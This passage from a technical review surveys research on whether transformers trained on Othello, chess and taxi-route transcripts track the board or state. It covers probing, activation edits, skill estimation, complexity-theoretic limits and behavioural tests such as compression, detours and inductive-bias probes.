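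The selected neurons did no better than a baseline in which *every* neuron's activity was set to an average, except in later layers, where the selection included many neurons. Maar calls this mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules. The test covered one family of rules, and Maar mentions that the code might contain a bug. So far, there is much better evidence for the rules that turn a board into legal moves than for the rules that build the board.

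### When the network breaks the rules

If the network relies on imperfect rules, it should sometimes make mistakes that a correct program would never make. Cao and colleagues let the synthetic model generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 contained only legal moves. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, that would mean about one illegal move in 500.

The paper's appendix defines the earlier 7.1% figure for move 58 as a cumulative probability, so it is the chance of at least one illegal move by that point. The chance at any single move is much smaller.

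Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. They took positions from random legal games, replaced the latest move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the resulting stream. When given a random legal move and a random illegal one, the first probe scored the illegal move higher 94% of the time. A second probe, which also had to name the class of violation, was right 78% of the time.

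The probe was worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, even though occupancy is the first part of the board the network computes. This is probably because legal transcripts never repeat a word, so training did not require the network to check for repeats. The square is also occupied after the move whether or not the move was legal.

Cao and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no labelled violations. They measured how far the residual stream moves from one position to the next, and compared these distances just before and just after each move. The distances tended to be unusually short after an illegal move. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with sparse autoencoder features, compared with 50% for guessing.

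These findings are correlations, and they fit either account of how the network computes the board, because both a bag of local rules and a compact algorithm could leave traces of an illegal move. The small but persistent error rate fits local rules better, though a network that ran a compact algorithm imprecisely could also produce it.

### A limit from complexity theory

Fitting many updates into few layers is also a problem in theory. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that, under certain assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track a chess board. The proof uses two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, and earlier work showed that transformers can solve only problems in this class. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm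 of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is to work out where five objects end up after a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues turn this into chess as follows:

1. Put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8.
2. Translate each swap into a fixed series of moves. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, for example, Black moves them around each other in six moves, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1.
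3. Ask whether the rook is on a8 at the end.

Anyone who can always track the board can answer this question, and so can solve the swapping problem. In source-target notation, a8a7 is written the same way whether a rook or a queen moves. Standard chess notation names the piece, which may make the task easier.

The result assumes that the two classes differ, that the network computes with limited numerical precision, and that games can be arbitrarily long. It also uses a specially constructed starting board and ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case, and ordinary games don't consist of endless swaps.

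The theorem's assumption about length doesn't hold for Othello, because no game has more than 60 moves. There are finitely many transcripts, so a fixed circuit could in principle store the answer for each one, although it would be enormous. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an eight-layer network that tracks Othello perfectly. The practical question is how many layers a network of reasonable size needs for games of a given length.

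Merrill and colleagues' experiments on problems similar to the swapping task suggest that transformers need more layers for longer sequences. A recurrent network needed only one layer. Transformers also needed more layers on a related problem inside TC⁰, even though the theorem doesn't apply there.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured the effect of length in chess. They trained transformers on 10 million human games to output the exact state after every move, including castling rights and move counters. These models received the correct state during training, unlike a transcript model, so the results show what the architecture can learn with direct help. The table gives the percentage of states in which every detail was right:

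| Layers | Human games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.69 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 74.44 | 8.58 |
| 4 | 99.86 | 59.45 |
| 6 | 99.96 | 72.93 |

The deeper models were also wider, so depth may not explain the whole improvement. The random games contain unfamiliar positions and are also longer than the human games, averaging about 328 moves instead of 69, counting both players' moves. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the lengths of human games, the four largest models they compared, including the transformer, each got between 96.6% and 99.0% of states right. Most of the transformer's drop therefore came from the greater length.

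### Does an accurate board imply an updating procedure?

A probe can read the board accurately from Othello-GPT, although the network has too few layers to update a board move by move. The probe measures only the resulting board, not how the network computed it. The network could do so by memorising openings, copying colours from earlier positions or combining local rules.

The copying mechanism resembles updating because it takes an earlier estimate of the board and applies the latest flips. But it works with several unfinished boards at once, so later layers can correct earlier layers' mistakes. Exactly how the network determines which discs to flip is still unclear.

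This distinction affects how far one can trust the readout outside the tested range. A correct updating program applies the same step after every move, so it is as reliable at move 300 as at move 30. The six-layer chess transformer was nearly perfect on human games but wrong about more than a quarter of the states in long random games, although the rules were the same.

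## Chess transcripts: a known board and unknown players

A list of chess moves determines the board position, just as a list of Othello moves does. But the main chess transcript models were trained on games between people, whose moves also depend on their skill. The moves reveal that skill only gradually, so an ideal observer knows the position but is unsure how skilled the players are.

### What a chess state contains

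Which moves are legal in chess depends on earlier moves as well as on where the pieces stand. Suppose both players begin by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares (1.e4 e5). In a second game they do the same, then each moves the king forward one square and back (2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8). Both games now have the same pieces on the same squares, with White to move. But in the second game neither player can ever castle, because castling requires a king that has not moved.

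Walker and Lyons describe a chess state with 75 labels. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares, and the other eleven cover the following:

| Component | What it records | How a move changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Side to move | White or Black | It alternates |
| Castling rights | Which of the four castling moves the players have not forfeited | A king move removes two, and the loss or first move of a rook removes one |
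| En passant | Where a pawn that has just advanced two squares is open to a special capture | A two-square advance sets it, and the next move clears it |
| Halfmove clock | Single moves since the last capture or pawn move | It resets or goes up by one |
| Fullmove number | The number of the current turn | It goes up by one after Black moves |

Every change in the last column depends only on the old state and the new move. The starting position is known and the transcript records every move, so the argument for Othello applies here too. After each complete move, the ideal observer's belief is a point mass on one state. Chess is slightly simpler because it has no passes, so an observer can tell whose turn it is by counting moves.

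These 75 labels are not enough to apply one rule, which lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. A complete state would also include a list of earlier positions. Walker and Lyons leave this list out, but the transcript determines it too.

### In the middle of a move

Othello-GPT receives each move as one token, but chess models often receive a move in parts. In standard notation, Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3, and a model that processes single characters receives "N", "f" and "3" separately. If White's first move begins with "N", the knight could be going to a3, c3, f3 or h3, so four boards are possible until the "f" narrows them to one.

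This uncertainty is about a move that the text has not finished, and the text still determines the last complete board and the characters since then. It matters for probing because, after the "N", a probe for the board after the move would have to predict the player's choice, while a probe for the board before the move reads a position that is already fixed.

### Reading the board from human games

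Toshniwal and colleagues prompted their chess model with unfinished moves of this kind. They tested only the model's outputs, and found that it needed access to the whole game history and that its performance dropped significantly when they replaced full attention with approximations.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the internal representations of a chess model. The board could be read only poorly from the earlier championship Othello model, which raised the question of whether networks form a readable board only when they train on random games. Karvonen suspected that the collection of human Othello games was too small, and so trained on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many.

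One network had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read games one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, and learned only to predict the next character. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Memorised games can't explain this, since in a sample of 100 games that the model played, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

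Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square on 10,000 games. Each probe classified its square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, giving 13 possible classes. On another 10,000 games, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one.

The same probes classified 74.7% and 75.0% of squares correctly on untrained networks. This baseline is high, probably because many squares are easy to guess. A king rarely crosses the board, for example, and many squares are usually empty. The effect of training is clearer in the error rate, which fell from 25.3% to 0.4% in the 16-layer network.

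The result supports Karvonen's guess that human games are no obstacle if there are enough of them, but it isn't a clean test because the game and the notation changed along with the amount of data.

The probing experiment also doesn't test relative colour coding. Karvonen labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", but trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and a second set for Black's. Within each set, "mine" and "yours" are just other names for the two colours. Distinguishing relative from absolute colour coding would require training a single set of probes on both players' moves.

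### Correct squares and correct states

An accuracy of 99.6% per square leaves an average of about 0.26 wrong squares per board. If every faulty board had just one wrong square, about 26% of boards would contain a mistake. Mistakes may well cluster on fewer boards, but the per-square accuracy guarantees only that about three in four boards are completely right.

*Chess-World-Model*, the benchmark that Walker and Lyons designed, counts an answer as correct only if all 75 labels are right. By that standard their six-layer transformer scored 72.9% on random games, but it got 99.3% of the individual labels right. The gap grows over the course of a game:

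| Single moves so far | Labels right (%) | Complete states right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| 80–100 | 99.85 | 89.75 |
| 160–180 | 99.68 | 79.95 |
| 240–260 | 99.56 | 72.82 |
| 320–340 | 98.69 | 37.61 |
| 400–420 | 96.04 | 0.04 |

The two move counters account for some of these failures. Human games rarely last 200 turns, so the model had little chance to learn such high numbers. But it also made errors on the pieces. In positions from random games, it got all 64 squares right only 81% of the time, compared with 85% for both counters. It got the side to move, castling rights and en passant labels all right in 98% of positions.

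The transformer's near-perfect score on human games hardly changed on positions whose pieces and rule labels had never occurred together in training (99.95%), so it had not just memorised positions. On the random games, Mamba-3, a recurrent network of similar size, got 81.1% of complete states right, more than the transformer did.

Since the moves determine the state, all these errors are failures of computation rather than results of missing information. The percentages don't apply to Karvonen's networks, which never received the correct board in training, but they show how many errors can remain despite a high score per square.

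### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use the board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it:

1. Let the network choose a move, and note which piece it wants to move, say a white pawn on c2.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the transcript unchanged.
3. Sample five new moves, and check whether they are legal on a board without that pawn.

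The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions:

| Network | Real board, no edit | Altered board, no edit | Real board, after edit | Altered board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.8 | 41.0 | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | 99.9 | 40.5 | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The unedited networks still score about 40% on the altered board because some of their sampled moves use other pieces.

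The edit leads the network to move other pieces as if the pawn on c2 were gone, rather than only discouraging it from moving that pawn. The third column of figures shows that at least 6.6% of the 16-layer network's moves are legal only without the pawn, such as a queen moving to c2. If the network had merely switched to other pieces, nearly all its new moves should be legal on the real board too.

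In one example, the edit that removed the pawn on c2 also made a probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position, at least one gave a legal move about 98% of the time, so part of the remaining error comes from using the same strength for every position.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the test on a newer 12-layer network whose preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. They trained it on fast games from Lichess, with separate tokens for each move's starting and ending squares. They added up the probability that the network gave to legal continuations, rather than sampling moves. Over nearly half a million edits, deleting a piece raised this total on the altered board from 0.41 to 0.89. Random vectors of the same length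 changed the network's first choice only about 1% of the time, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size.

They also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, which barely improved on making no edit. This fits the earlier chess results in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, where autoencoder features reconstructed the pieces with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes.

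### The same board by different routes

Davis and colleagues also asked whether their network's activations depend only on the board. They grouped move sequences that ended with the same arrangement of pieces and measured how similar the activations were within each group. Relative to the average for all positions, the cosine similarity rose from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last.

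The evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the residual stream is path independent. A similarity of 0.70 still allows substantial differences between routes to the same position. Sequences that reach the same position also tend to share most of their moves, so a comparison with positions in general can't separate the effect of a shared board from that of shared moves.

Full path independence would be a flaw in a network that predicts human games. Two games can reach the same position, one through careful play and the other through mistakes that cancelled out. The legal moves are identical, but the players in the second game are more likely to make another mistake.

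### A belief about the board and the players

Write $h$ for the moves so far, $b(h)$ for the board they lead to, and $\theta$ for the players' skill. The ideal observer's belief about both is

$$P(b,\theta \mid h) = \mathbf{1}[\,b=b(h)\,]\;P(\theta \mid h).$$

The first factor is 1 for the actual board and 0 for every other, so the belief is a point mass as far as the board is concerned. The second factor is an ordinary distribution. By Bayes' rule, after moves $m_1,\dots,m_t$,

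$$P(\theta \mid m_1\dots m_t) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(m_i \mid b_{i-1},\theta),$$

where $b_{i-1}$ is the board before move $i$. In Othello, the probability of a move cancelled out of the belief about the board, because only one board was possible. Here it doesn't cancel, because strong and weak players choose the same move with different probabilities.

The observer knows the first board but not who is playing, so it no longer meets the earlier condition of knowing the starting state. The other condition for certainty, that each move leads from a given state to only one next state, still holds for combinations of board and skill if skill stays constant during the game. It fails too if the players get tired or run short of time in ways that the transcript doesn't record.

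Doubt about a player's strength disappears slowly. As an invented example, suppose a strong player finds the best move 60% of the time and a weak player 40% of the time, and that the player is equally likely to be strong or weak at first. Each best move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by 1.5, and any other move divides them by 1.5.

| Moves seen from this player | Probability of a strong player | Chance that the next move is best |
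|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 best | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 best | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 5 best, then 3 others | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The last column averages the two players' habits, weighted by the observer's belief about which player is moving. The observer never becomes completely certain which player it is, because either one could have produced any sequence of moves.

Real players' skill also becomes apparent slowly. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a separate model for each of seven skill groups, which predicts a move from the few moves before it. To classify a game, the method adds up the surprisal (the negative log probability) of its moves under each model and picks the group with the lowest total. If all groups are equally common, this picks the most probable $\theta$ under Bayes' rule. From the first 16 single moves, the method was right at most 31.7% of the time, compared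 with 14.3% for guessing among seven equal groups. The models don't track the board, so a better observer could probably infer skill from fewer moves.

Recent moves and the clock also seem to help predict human moves, in addition to the board and the players' skill. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, trained a network to predict human moves from the position, the players' ratings, the last 20 moves and the clock. Including the recent moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a position-only baseline, and information about time added another 2.38. The final model predicted 55.2% of moves correctly. Some of the gain may come from the larger network rather than the added information.

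A model has less to infer if the transcript includes the players' ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess model called Allie whose input includes both players' skill levels as special tokens. Karvonen's networks received no ratings, and the chess model in *Transcendence* (2024) received only the moves and the outcome of the game, so these models had to infer the players' skill from their play.

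### Probing for skill

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe of an untrained network. But most games in the collection had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even an uninformed guess would usually be close.

A second probe had the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one. On untrained networks it scored 69.3% and 70.2%, perhaps because some signs of skill, such as the choice of opening, can be detected from the moves with little processing.

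The board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer network, while the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that this estimate then affects which move it selects. The probe scores are consistent with this, but they don't show how the two computations interact.

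### Changing the skill estimate

To see whether the represented skill affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average from 2,000 low-skill games. Adding the resulting vector should make the network play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. The edited networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated at roughly 1300. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win:

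| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves first | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves first | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the vector helps only slightly when games begin from the normal starting position. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already stronger than the network, so the network had little hidden ability to bring out.

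After 20 random moves, the unedited 16-layer network wins far less often. A good predictor of human games should do this, because random moves look like the moves of weak players, who usually go on playing badly. To test this explanation, Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low skill. Adding the vector then recovered about half of the lost win rate without giving the network any new information about the board. Much of the drop therefore came from how the network used the position rather than from failing to track it.

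*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction between representing a position and playing it well. It studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings. The test used positions where Maia-2 blundered when given low ratings and found the best move when given high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whatever the rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Low ratings evidently changed how the network used the relevant information without removing it. But Maia-2 receives both the board and the ratings as inputs, so it infers neither from a transcript.

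Karvonen's vector may contain more than an estimate of skill. Strong and weak players reach different kinds of positions, so the difference between their average activations will partly reflect those positions. The edits show that the vector changes how well the network plays, but this doesn't establish that it changes the network's belief about who is playing.

### Why two classes are not a posterior

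The skill probe is good evidence that the network's activations contain information about the players, but much weaker evidence that they contain the distribution $P(\theta \mid h)$. The probe could reach 90% accuracy if the network stored only a single best guess of the rating, or even a running count of blunders.

Suppose one move history indicates a rating close to 1800, while another is equally consistent with 1500 and 2100. The average is 1800 in both cases, but the ideal predictions may differ, because a mixture of weak and strong players doesn't necessarily choose moves like an average player. A belief state has to distinguish these histories. Karvonen didn't test the classifier on such distinctions and excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are the hardest to place in one of the two groups.

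Looking at the probe's output probabilities wouldn't help much either. A posterior is calibrated if, for example, the player is highly skilled in 70% of the cases where it gives a 70% chance of high skill. But a probe learns from the true ratings how to turn activations into probabilities. If the activations encoded only a count of blunders, the probe could learn that five blunders mean a 20% chance of high skill. Its output might then be well calibrated even though the network didn't represent any probability.

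A more direct test would check whether the represented belief changes after each move by the amount that Bayes' rule requires. The test would need the exact probability of every move at every level of skill, which nobody has for human players. Researchers can calculate the true board from a transcript and look up the players' ratings, but they can't calculate the ideal observer's belief about those ratings.

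## Whether the model keeps the whole board or only what legal moves require

A network that predicts random Othello games has no player skill to infer, so to predict a single move it needs only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal. Linear probes can read nearly every disc from Othello-GPT, which suggests that it keeps far more than this minimum. Other researchers have tested behaviour instead, checking whether a network's predictions fit the rules over whole games and whether it uses the board when it learns a new task. Some of their results look much worse than the probe scores, though not all of these results conflict with the scores.

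### A high score without a board

In cumulative Connect-4, the model that ignores the board and gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 makes a mistake only when some column is full. Each column holds between 0 and $n$ discs, so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

The score is 99.3% with 1,000 rows, but the same model would score 34% with the six rows of ordinary Connect-4. The score therefore depends on the height of the board rather than on anything the model has learned.

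Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model would have recovered the complete rules if it predicted correctly after *every* history. A model that scores 99.3% may not have recovered them, because its mistakes can all occur where the state matters.

Othello is a harder test because the legal squares change with almost every move, so no fixed prediction works for long. An untrained network's top choice was illegal 93% of the time. The synthetic model's predictions are almost always legal, which shows that it has information about the board, but the next-move partition alone would be enough for that accuracy.

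### Comparing whole continuations

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two boards have different futures, some continuation is legal on one and illegal on the other. For example, Black can play C7 after C5, C6 but not after D6, C6. Vafa, Chen and colleagues call the shortest such continuations the boundary between the two boards.

To compare a model with the rules, they need to say which continuations the model allows. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Let $L^W(q)$ be the legal continuations from board $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the continuations that the model accepts after history $s$. Let $B^W$ be the true boundary and $B^m$ the model's own boundary, which has the same definition with "accepted" in place of "legal". For histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to boards $q_1$ and $q_2$,

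$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences between the boards that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes between them that are real. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has a recall of zero for every pair of different boards, however tall the columns are.

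The *distinction* test applies both measures to histories that lead to different boards. The *compression* test uses histories that lead to the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. The true boundary between these histories is empty, so any continuation that the model accepts after only one of them is a mistake. The researchers sample 30 continuations per pair, each running to the end of the game. A pair scores 0 if any of them is such a mistake and 1 otherwise.

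They applied these tests to the two Othello-GPT models:

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's predictions match the rules almost perfectly, even over long continuations. This rules out anything like the Connect-4 model, but it doesn't show that the residual stream records every disc's position at any one point, such as after move 20, because the network receives each new move as input and can work out the legal moves again from the longer transcript.

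The championship model's compression score of zero is harder to interpret. In random games, each legal move usually has a probability well above 1% and each illegal move should have almost none, so the exact threshold hardly matters. But human players choose many legal moves only rarely, and a model of their play may give such a move 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves each would involve about 1,500 comparisons with the threshold. If just 0.5% of these came out differently for the two histories, independently of each other, the pair would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

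An ideal predictor of human games could fail this way too, since two histories that lead to the same board may contain different evidence about the players. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the 1% threshold as ad hoc and designed their own test to avoid it. The low distinction recall is still a bad sign, but a model of human play could also lose recall by giving poor legal moves less than 1% probability.

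### Detours

A simpler test lets the model play a game but sometimes replaces its move with another legal one. In random detours, the replacement is a random legal move. In adversarial detours, it is the legal move that the model ranks lowest. The table gives the percentage of games that stayed legal in the Othello experiments of Vafa, Chen and colleagues:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
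|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Championship, adversarial | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

Even rare detours often lead the championship model to make illegal moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 55% of 60-move games have no detour, and these should stay legal. Since 66% of all games stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with a detour can have done so.

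The model's ordinary error rate makes this collapse less surprising. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time on human games outside its training set. If such errors were independent, a 60-move game would stay legal only about 4% of the time, close to the 5% measured with 10% detours. The perfect score without detours is the result that needs explaining. When the model always plays its top move, it probably follows common openings and lines of play, where it makes few mistakes.

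The same calculation works for the synthetic model. Garg found that its top move was legal 99.94% of the time, which implies that about 97% of complete games should stay legal. Random detours don't make its task harder, because it trained on games of random moves. They are unfamiliar only to the championship model. The detour test therefore shows how small error rates add up over a game and how much the championship model depends on familiar play.

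### Failing the test with a correct map

A low compression score doesn't prove that a network has lost track of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The model trained on random walks nearly always predicted a legal turn, but its compression score was only 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets that could not exist.

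Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined this model's activations and found a much better map. They could read the taxi's current intersection correctly 99.7% of the time on held-out routes. When they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they used random intersections' activation directions for the edit.

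They then looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, where both routes in a pair led to the same intersection. The researchers could read the correct intersection from the activations for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures occurred during the continuations, which often took the taxi through many moves while it was still far from its destination. This was rare in training. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the intersection at the end of the routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases.

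A compression failure can mean that the network represents one state as two, or that it represents the state correctly but makes a mistake some moves later. The championship Othello model may have both problems. Probes misread about six squares per board in that model, so its board representation is worse than the taxi model's map.

### Fine-tuning on random functions of the board

If a network has organised its knowledge around the board, it should use the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when its examples allow several. For Othello, the test works as follows:

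1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each board.
2. Take 100 move histories, label each with the number of the board it leads to, and fine-tune the network on these examples.
3. Record the network's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 different assignments, and see which histories tend to receive the same prediction.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the board after history $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

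$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$D_{\text{IB}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ and $D_{\text{IB}}$ are both scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. $R$ measures whether the network treats histories with the same board alike, and $D_{\text{IB}}$ measures whether it distinguishes different boards. Both are necessary, since a network that always output 1 would score perfectly on $R$ without distinguishing any boards.

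The tests covered a transformer and four other kinds of network that process a sequence through a running memory. Each was trained on 20 million Othello games to predict moves. The comparison networks started from random weights instead.

| Network | Respects board, untrained | Respects board, pretrained | Distinguishes boards, untrained | Distinguishes boards, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
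| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello left the transformer's first score unchanged and lowered its second, even though its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

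To find out what the networks use instead, they divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second. All five networks scored higher on the second group. The networks treat two boards more alike if the same moves are legal on both, which suggests that the set of legal next moves influences how they generalise.

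But legal moves can't be the whole explanation. A network that generalised only by legal moves would score 0 on boards with the same legal moves and 1 on boards with different ones. The transformer's scores are much closer together, and it often fails to distinguish boards whose legal moves differ.

### Stored content and new learning

These results seem hard to reconcile with probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT, but the tests use different networks and measure different things. The transformer in the fine-tuning tests has 12 layers and streams of 768 numbers, while Othello-GPT has 8 layers and streams of 512. Probing tests what information can be read from a network's activations without changing the network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the tests measure which patterns the network learns from a few examples.

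A network could represent every disc on the board and still score poorly on a test of distinguishing boards. Suppose it stores the squares in linear form and fine-tuning learns a weighted sum of them. Two boards that differ by only a disc or two will then usually get similar sums, and so the same prediction. The test counts this as a failure because its labels are random, so similar boards need not share one. For most real tasks, treating similar boards alike would be sensible.

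The test histories also make the untrained transformer a hard baseline to interpret. Vafa, Chang and colleagues noticed that in ordinary game records, histories with the same board are nearly always reorderings of the same moves, so a network could score well by ignoring move order. To prevent this, they used 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another. But they also included the shorter beginnings of these openings. Two beginnings with different sets of moves always lead to different boards, because different squares are occupied, so a network that only recorded which moves had occurred could still separate many boards. This might partly explain why the untrained transformer scored so well.

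The scores also depend on how many examples the network receives, so no single pair of scores measures how strongly it relies on the board. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting the board and 0.363 for distinguishing boards. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853.

A further experiment in the same paper used natural functions of the board instead of random ones. The researchers trained each network to judge which colour has more discs, whether Black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. These are the transformer's accuracies:

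| New task | Untrained | Pretrained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top half or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge discs | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The first task is the most informative because discs that have no effect on the next move still count towards the total. Pretraining reduced the error rate from 24.6% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning could have taught the network some of what it was missing, but the network without pretraining was also fine-tuned and did much worse. This is evidence that the pretrained network retains more information about the board than which moves are legal.

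The taxi model shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish the individual states. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal turns, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the direction that represents the intersection was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. The researchers call this affordance packing, and they could still read the exact intersection almost perfectly.

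They also found that this arrangement makes some errors harmless. The representations overlap, so the model sometimes confuses two intersections, but confusing two in the same group doesn't matter for the next move because the same turns are legal at both. In a smaller taxi model, the groups appeared first during training and the individual intersections became distinct later. If Othello networks have a similar structure, that would explain why probes found a nearly complete board while fine-tuning showed a bias towards legal moves. They may not, though, because a taxi's state is one intersection, while an Othello board combines 64 squares.

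### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real boards exactly. The researchers suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

How surprising it is for a wrong board to give the right legal moves depends on the stage of the game. After C5, C6, D6, White can play C4 or E6. Seven discs are on the board, and flipping any one of them changes White's legal moves. For example, flipping D4 to white adds D7, and flipping C6 to black adds B7. At this stage, a wrong board would be very unlikely to give the right legal moves unless the network favoured boards that do.

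Late in the game, even random errors about the board would often leave the legal moves unchanged. If only H8 is empty, for example, its row, column and diagonal contain 21 discs. The other 42 can't affect whether H8 is legal, so a network could get all of them wrong without changing which moves are legal. A fair comparison would therefore measure how often the same number of random errors, at the same point in the game, leaves the legal moves unchanged.

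A predictor could also safely discard the colours of the 42 discs, because no later move depends on them. Earlier in the game, there is less to discard, because a disc that doesn't matter for the next move may matter ten moves later. Training therefore favours keeping nearly the whole board for most of the game. The linear probe results fit this account. In Garg's comparison, the probe recovered 92% of what flips add to a board, far more than one would expect if the network kept only the set of legal moves.

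### An opponent that searches for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity actively looked for the weakest points of chess networks, rather than relying on random games or detours. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history that hasn't ended the game. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and the test needs no probability threshold because it uses only the model's top choice.

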